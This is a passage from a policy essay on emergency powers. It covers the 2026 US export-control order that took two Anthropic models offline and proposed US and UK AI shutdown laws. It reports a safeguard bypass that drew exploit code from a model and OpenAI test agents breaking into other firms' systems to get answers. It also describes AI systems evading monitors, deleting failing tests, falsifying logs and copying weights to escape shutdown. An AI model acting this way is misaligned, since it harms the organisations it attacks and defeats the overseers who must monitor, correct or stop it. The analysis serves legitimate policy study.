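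The legal reasons would probably have kept ministers from using the 2004 Act even if it had required fewer votes. But ministers' main argument for a bill was that Parliament could examine it before it took effect, and this didn't apply to the lockdown. The Act's tests make it a last resort, which steers ministers towards other laws first, even if those laws have weaker safeguards.

Ministers continued to use urgent procedures after the first weeks. By March 2022 the government had put 582 pandemic regulations before Parliament, 118 of which took effect before members had approved them. Some of these were hard to justify as urgent. On 11 May 2020, for example, the government advised people to wear face coverings, but it used the urgent procedure to make them compulsory in stages between 15 June and 22 August. It amended the rules on international travel to England 57 times, and prosecutors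 sometimes charged people under versions that no longer applied.

The inquiry suggested that ministers could have relied on the 2004 Act for the first month or so, with a vote within a week, to give Parliament more than three days to consider the coronavirus bill. This seems sensible, though it would probably require changes to the triple lock. The UK government has agreed to review the Act by March 2027, including whether to adjust its safeguards.

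### An American law with no real end date

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 grew out of a 1917 law on trading with wartime enemies. Congress wanted a separate peacetime law with more limits. To use it, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad and declare a national emergency. The president can then block, regulate or prohibit a wide range of transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents have mostly used these powers for sanctions, such as a ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone.

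An IEEPA emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, which the president can do alone. President Carter declared the first in 1979, during the Iranian hostage crisis, and it is still in force, along with dozens of others. The number in force has climbed steadily since the mid-1980s, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so in practice it needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

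### The 2025 tariffs

In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He put a 25 percent tariff on most goods from Canada and Mexico. On 2 April he announced a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of them. Within about a week, the trade-deficit tariff on Chinese goods rose from 34 to 84 and then to 125 percent, and the drug tariff added another 20 percentage points.

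Small businesses and 12 states sued. The US Court of International Trade ruled on 28 May 2025 that the tariffs were unlawful, and an appeals court largely agreed in August. The tariffs stayed in force because the lower courts suspended their own rulings while the government appealed (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of goods. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that those words "cannot bear such weight". IEEPA never mentions tariffs or duties, and the government could not name any other law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

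IEEPA plainly lets the president ban imports, and the government's best argument was that it should therefore also let him impose tariffs, which are milder. The majority replied that a tariff differs in kind because it raises money from Americans, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Three of the six justices in the majority added that Congress would not hand over so large a power in vague language. They noted that other tariff laws grant the power explicitly and often limit the rate or duration.

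*Trade Regulation by Emergency* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls the ruling "narrow, but significant". The justices did not decide whether trade deficits are an emergency, a question the government said no court could review. A president can still declare an emergency on the same grounds and use the powers that IEEPA does list. Canada's judges went further and examined whether there had been an emergency.

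On the day of the ruling, Trump proclaimed new tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which caps them at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them. Like the British ministers, he switched to another law, but this one had tighter limits than the law he had been using.

### How quickly each check worked

The times below run from the day each government announced its measures. For the United States, that is 2 April 2025.

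| Check | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: House of Commons vote | 7 days | Confirmed the emergency |
| Canada: mandatory inquiry | 1 year | Found that the government met the threshold |
| Canada: Federal Court | 23 months | Ruled the declaration unlawful |
| Canada: Federal Court of Appeal | 47 months | Upheld the Federal Court |
| Britain: Commons vote on the first lockdown | 6 weeks | Approved it |
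| US: Court of International Trade | 8 weeks | Ruled the tariffs unlawful, without immediate effect |
| US: Supreme Court | 10½ months | Ended the tariffs |

None of the court rulings ended a measure within its first ten months. The American trade court ruled quickly, but its decision changed nothing for importers until the appeals ended. Judges have a reason to suspend such rulings, since cancelling tariffs and then restoring them would be disruptive, but the delay burdens the people who have to obey the measure in the meantime. In Canada the banks had released the accounts long before Mosley ruled, so his decision could only guide later governments and support claims for damages.

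An early vote is much faster, but it tests whether the government has enough political support, not whether it has obeyed the law. Canada's House of Commons approved an emergency declaration that two courts later found unlawful. A vote at least forces ministers to defend their decision in public while they can still change it.

This check is weaker in the United States because Congress has to act to stop an emergency, whereas in Canada the government has to ask for approval. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs. The House of Representatives had already adopted a rule suspending the deadline for voting on such resolutions, so its members did not have to vote.

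Automatic expiry is the only one of these checks that works without anyone acting, but its strength depends on who can renew the power. Extending emergency powers past Canada's 30-day limit or Britain's takes a vote in parliament, while extending them past IEEPA's one-year limit takes only the president's signature. India's shutdown orders, which expire after 15 days, can also be renewed without a legislative vote.

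Britain's Coronavirus Act had a longer sunset clause, under which most of its temporary powers expired after two years, in March 2022. Ministers also had to report to Parliament on the law every two months. Two years is a long time for emergency powers, and many of the most intrusive rules were in regulations made under the 1984 law, which didn't limit how long they could last. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that urgent regulations normally expire within two months. The government called sunset clauses useful but would not commit to using them in every case.

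A mandatory inquiry is slower than a vote but can find out much more. Rouleau's commission questioned the prime minister under oath and published internal documents, all within a year of the emergency. Its findings did not bind anyone, and the government under investigation had appointed the commissioner, although the Act left it no choice about holding an inquiry. British ministers had promised an independent review within a year of any use of the 2004 Act. Because they never used the Act, the promise did not apply, and the pandemic inquiry's report on their decisions came out more than five years after the first lockdown. (That inquiry had a far larger subject, so it would have taken longer in any case.)

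These checks would be harder to avoid if they applied to a type of measure instead of a single statute. A legislature could require a vote within seven days on any order that confines people to their homes or freezes their bank accounts, whichever law the government cites. Otherwise, officials can choose the law with the fewest conditions. A new emergency law for AI would have the same problem, since officials could still use older powers such as export control law, the basis for the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models.

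## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreign nationals from two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) noted that the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The order used an old power and required no capability beyond Anthropic's ordinary ability to remove a model from its service.

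### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix such flaws. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

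Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. By the government's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

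| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m.; Anthropic disables both models by midnight |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress send Commerce 12 questions |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
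| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The partial easing on 26 June covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change that list "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

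### Is-informed letters and deemed exports

Commerce can control a product by publishing a rule, but it usually has to invite comments and wait. An "is-informed" letter is faster. Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it issued a public rule.

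Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a licence "until further notice" before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

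The order applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa is a foreign person, but a citizen or lawful permanent resident is not. The rule makes sense for blueprints, since someone who has studied them can take the knowledge home.

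### Whether using a model exports it

People who use Fable 5 send prompts and get answers, but the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that its supporters thought Commerce did not yet have that authority.

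Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, because such access does not reveal how the technology works. Commerce's most promising reply would be to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this.

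But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that access to a model likewise should not count as a controlled release just because the model could be distilled. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, since distilling a model may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

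Rozenshtein suggested a theory that fits the danger better. If a model gives a foreign user information necessary to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might itself be an export of technology. The theory's weakness is that Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not single out dangerous answers or identify the controlled items they might help someone make.

Weights are the clearest candidate for export control because anyone who has them can run the model. A control on weights alone, however, would have affected foreign employees at Anthropic and left ordinary users alone. It might also have locked out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added the weights of advanced models to the control list, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. (Mayer Brown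 describes this as a policy of not enforcing it.)

The critics have the better argument about remote access. The order's worldwide scope also weakens Commerce's position, because a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is an odd basis for disconnecting a Canadian programmer. Still, Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least "facially plausible", and the government lifted the controls before any court settled the question. The Harvard Law Review essay also considered the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 as an alternative and found it an even weaker basis.

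### How a ban on foreigners reached everyone

Anthropic had not built its service to check nationality. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that opening an account takes little more than an email address and users can hide their location with a virtual private network. Knowing users' locations would not have been enough anyway, since the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

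A rushed check would have exposed Anthropic to prosecution. If, for illustration, the models had 100 million foreign users and the check wrongly admitted one in a thousand, Anthropic would have been serving 100,000 people without a licence. A total shutdown removed that risk, and most of the harm it caused fell on customers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, noted that a shutdown might also have served a political purpose. That may be true, since an outage for everyone attracts more attention than a partial one, but the legal risk would have been enough to explain the shutdown.

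R Street called compliance with a foreigners-only ban "completely impossible". That was probably true on the evening of 12 June, but not given more time. The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by naming approved organisations and covering their foreign employees, so nobody had to check each user's nationality. Commerce could have started with such a list for Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already selected. Fable 5 was harder because it was open to the public, and any delay to prepare identity checks would have left the reported bypass available.

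### The security dispute

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, made the government's case publicly. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a bypass that made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. By his account, the order was a last resort after a refusal.

On the day of the order, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. It added that no AI company knows how to make safeguards that nobody can bypass, so applying the government's standard to all of them would essentially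 stop new releases.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake. Some outside support came from a security researcher quoted by R Street, who had reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's researchers were asking what "normal defenders" would ask. Anthropic also says that Commerce's own testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. The government has published no technical evidence to the contrary.

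The government had a better argument for the order than the seriousness of those flaws. Outsiders had found a bypass within three days of release, and officials could not yet know how much further it would go. Anthropic itself described the model behind the safeguards as better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. These facts could justify a stop of a few days while people tested the bypass. They are a weaker justification for an 18-day stop, and weaker still for withdrawing Mythos 5 from vetted users who already had fewer safeguards by design.

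### Speed, precision and reversal

The order took effect in less than seven hours, faster than the fix for Firefox's expired certificate reached its first users. It worked because Anthropic ran the models on a hosted service. A similar order could not have recalled downloaded weights or withdrawn Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Anthropic says could find the same flaws.

The control was badly imprecise. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, lost access for its whole business even though only some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The claim comes from a lawsuit, but it shows how a business built on one hosted model can stop overnight.

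Some of those who lost access were trying to prevent cyberattacks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. Defenders in allied countries also lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems. The American organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June had been without it for two weeks.

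Switching the models back on was technically easy, and Fable 5 returned the day after the controls ended, though customers using it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited slightly longer. Getting permission took longer because Commerce had not announced any conditions that Anthropic could meet to end the ban. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks harmless coding requests more often, and some users complained of worse performance within days, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

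### Reasons, review and equal treatment

Anthropic says Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. It had no end date, whereas even India's shutdown rules require published reasons and limit each order to 15 days.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the missing standard in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked who had tested the model, whether Commerce had tested competing models the same way, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would end the ban and who would decide. Another question concerned the interim-controls provision, which they said required consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce could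 classify the models as an emerging technology.

Legion's lawsuit offered a more direct check. The company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded Commerce's statutory authority. The controls ended seven days later, which gave the government an obvious argument that the court had nothing left to decide.

Anthropic's earlier dispute with the administration made the order look suspicious. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Just Security said it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic and urged the department to explain the threat and the remedy. R Street called the order a selective use of export controls against a disfavoured firm.

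None of this proves retaliation. The government asked OpenAI to limit its next model two weeks later, so Anthropic was not its only concern. OpenAI agreed to the request, while Anthropic had reportedly refused one. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. But officials could have answered the accusation easily if they had published a standard and applied it to comparable models.

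The order also comes close to mission creep. Export controls, a tool for stopping particular sales to particular buyers, had become a way to recall a consumer product, including from Americans. Commerce could still say that its purpose had not changed, since export controls have always aimed to keep dangerous technology from adversaries.

### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that called for a voluntary system for testing new models. According to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, developers may ask the government whether a model they are building counts as a "covered frontier model", a category defined by a classified benchmark. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days.

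The executive order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. This means the section doesn't create a licensing power, but it doesn't stop Commerce from using one from another law. R Street read the wording more broadly, as a ban on mandatory licensing that the Anthropic order then violated.

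Under the new arrangement, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for the restriction. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

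The administration finished the framework at the end of July but refused to publish it. Officials briefed a handful of companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that others in the industry worried that firms left out of the meeting would not volunteer for a process they knew little about. The public was also getting less evidence about the models, because officials had told CAISI to pause its published reviews while the government implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

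The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, as described in its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. According to the government's list of them, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the framework is seven pages long, and another 28 records tell AI companies which trusted partners may use a model before its release. The earliest of those 28 dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework. The government cited a May draft of the executive order as the legal authority for the system.

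The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. Those are understandable reasons to withhold the names, and perhaps the classified benchmark. They are less convincing reasons to withhold the whole framework, since a company could learn how to submit a model, how long a review lasts and how to contest a decision without learning anything about hacking.

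### Licensing in practice

Critics on the left and right now say that the United States licenses frontier AI models without admitting it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every company that receives a "voluntary" request. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the system involuntary preapproval on 26 June. The government has not accepted that description, and the executive order still lets companies decline to take part.

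"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had a model ready and waited for official approval to sell it widely. It is harder to judge how far the practice extends, because as Conner (2026) pointed out in October in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. A company that refuses a request might face no consequences, but its lawyers know that Anthropic reportedly refused one in June and had its two best models taken offline within days.

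Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It sees the proposed AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt at some of this. The Center would apply these safeguards whichever legal authority officials used, so another is-informed letter would be subject to them too.

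## Proposed AI shutdown laws and the limits of cutting power

The June 2026 order worked because Anthropic could switch off its own models and chose to obey. Lawmakers in Washington and London want a shutdown power for worse cases, in which an AI system acts against its operator's wishes or the operator can't or won't stop it. A real case of an AI system acting against its operator's wishes came to light in July 2026.

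### The OpenAI break-in

The incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, shortly before the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, involved AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. While searching for the test answers, the agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that they worked together to do it.

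OpenAI was running the test itself, so it could stop its own agents without a government order, but it needed to notice what they were doing before they reached someone else's computers. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, nevertheless cites rogue AI incidents as a reason to legislate immediately, and says companies must slow their "race to build powerful technology they cannot control".

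### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, with support from both parties.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, priced at current US cloud rates. It applies to companies that run such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

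The revenue test is badly worded. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so that model earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means a single model, every new model would be exempt until the following January at the earliest. The sensible reading is that all of a company's large models count together, but a company resisting an order would have a reason to argue otherwise. Models still in internal testing raise the same doubt because they earn nothing.

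CISA would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year. That should limit the kind of drift that made the 250-point trading halt too sensitive. Here, though, drift would make the $100 million threshold less sensitive, because equally capable models would fall below it as computing gets cheaper.

Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from processing requests, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down completely. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model's output, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving dependent services to an earlier version. It could decide to require none of these milder steps.

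### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
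- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disabling a monitor or getting hold of its own weights.

CISA could act only after an incident had happened, though a model hiding from a monitor would count as one even if nobody had been hurt. The requirement leaves a larger gap for human misuse, because CISA probably could not act if someone had found a way past a model's safeguards but had not yet done any damage with it. The bill therefore probably would not have covered the bypass that led to the June order against Anthropic.

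The fourth category, on the other hand, is too broad because it sets no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that deletes a customer's failing tests to make its program appear to work has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is a requirement that any order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

### Whether the July incident would count

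The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is reasonable because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and should not face a shutdown order for finding it. But OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face.

The government would have the stronger argument. It could say that the exclusion did not apply because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" is a separate category, that the bill doesn't define it, and that the whole episode took place during a structured test.

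A company would have to obey an order while this argument went on, so the ambiguity might not delay a shutdown. It could do more harm at the reporting stage. Companies must report a covered incident to CISA within 15 days, but a company that believed its incident was exempt would not report it. CISA might then never learn that there was anything to stop. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment.

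### Appeals, fines and missing drills

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The bill gives customers no right to challenge an order, although they may lose more than the developer.

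The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test that a company could pass to have it lifted. Commerce's letter to Anthropic had the same defect. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that barely meets the $500 million revenue test takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and could afford the fine for a long time. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry such a company more than the fine would.

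The bill requires no drills, so CISA would check that a shutdown had worked only after ordering a real one. Reactor operators, by contrast, start their backup generators every month to find faults before an emergency. The bill also excuses any violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a faulty report, but it might also excuse a shutdown mechanism that failed in an emergency.

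Some opponents think the control itself is the danger, as the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues. The Athens wiretaps partly support this view, since the intruders used a function that the manufacturer had built in for the police. But the bill would not give CISA its own switch. The company would carry out each order, so an intruder would still have to break into the company. Sudden loss of service is the more likely harm, especially if hospitals or utilities come to depend on one model.

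The House referred the bill to committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Britain's last-resort power

The British proposal began as NC12, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would let ministers direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. Alex Sobel is a Labour MP, and his 11 co-sponsors included two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent.

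Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. They could act before a catastrophe occurred if one was reasonably likely, but only after a compromise had happened. The power would cover human misuse of AI and would not exclude incidents during testing. The July incident would still probably not have qualified, because stealing test answers falls far short of large-scale disruption of essential services.

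NC12 covers preparation much more fully than the American bill. Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide a secure channel for ministers' instructions and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could not restart until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. But all of this would depend on later regulations, because the amendment only allows ministers to create the power.

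House of Lords members Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding proposed a revised version in the summer. Their version, in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, extends the duties to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale and adds prison sentences of up to two years.

| | H.R. 9917 | British amendments |
|---|---|---|
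| Who must prepare | Large AI companies | Data-centre operators; AI providers too in the Lords version |
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred | A compromise that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Regular exercises | No | Yes |
| Report to legislature | Yes, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate if possible |
| Court | Federal appeals court | High Court, which can award compensation |
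| End date | None | None, but there are conditions for restarting |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | Two years in prison (Lords version) |

The British drafting also has faults. The right to apply to the High Court covers the closing of premises and other enforcement steps, but not the original shutdown direction, which an operator would have to challenge through ordinary judicial review. In the Lords version, a new subsection on prison sentences shifted the numbering, so the clauses on notice and court relief now refer to the wrong subsections. This error is easy to correct, but it affects the main protection against misuse. Parliament would also get a debate but no vote, unlike under the 2004 Act, which has never been used.

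### Why the British government said no

The House of Commons debated NC12 on 16 June 2026 but did not vote on it. Sobel told MPs that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Other speakers worried about switches in foreign hands. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, mentioned the American order that had cut off access to Fable 5 four days earlier. Another committee chair warned that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses bought from China. The Commons then passed the bill without the amendment, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

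Clement-Jones called the proposed shutdown power a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Andy Burnham's government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*). The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available or companies developed it elsewhere, according to a BBC report reposted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

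The government is right about a model that runs abroad, because no British order can switch it off. Its argument is much weaker for a system in a British data centre that is attacking British hospitals, where a shutdown would at least stop that copy. A better objection might have been that the bill already lets ministers give regulated companies directions on national security grounds, so they may have part of this power without the amendment. But those directions would not come with NC12's exercises or secure channels unless ministers ordered the exercises and channels in advance.

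The government chose to strengthen detection instead. On 19 October it tabled its own amendment to help officials work out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The details are to follow in later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

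A major vote on the bill was due on 24 November. Eight days earlier, a Lords committee said the government "appears complacent" about threats to the country, according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). Even if the Lords add the last-resort power, the government can ask its Commons majority to remove it.

### The ladder from monitoring to the power grid

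Both proposals assume that someone can carry out the order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper published on 28 October, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly stop an AI system by cutting its electricity while staying within the law.

They set out six responses, from the mildest to the most drastic, and a reason why each might fail:

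| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect voluntarily and revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
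| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough to defeat it |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

In an obvious national catastrophe, officials would probably ignore the legal obstacles, so the paper concentrates on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. In its example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted version or the machines it runs on.

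H.R. 9917 would be little help here. A mid-sized firm would probably earn less than $500 million from the technology, so CISA could not give it an order. CISA might be able to order the original developer to act, but the developer couldn't comply. The data-centre operator could stop the agent, but the bill doesn't cover companies that only rent out space. The British amendments cover data-centre operators, so they would work better if the data centre were in Britain.

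Colgan and colleagues argue that an AI system trying to avoid shutdown would work to cause all the failures in the example, for instance by deceiving the people who could give the order, so the combination is less unlikely than it might seem. Fukushima's generators were also disabled by common-cause failures, but here the common cause would be an opponent. They accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

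An AI model could leave a data centre very quickly. For example, an ordinary connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, in about 13 minutes. Cutting the network would stop this, while cutting the power might not, but the network may be hard to cut. Indian officials can cut off most mobile users by contacting three companies, whereas an American data centre may connect through many private carriers. The paper describes the legal powers over these carriers as ill-suited, untested or both.

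### Why cutting the power might not stop the computers

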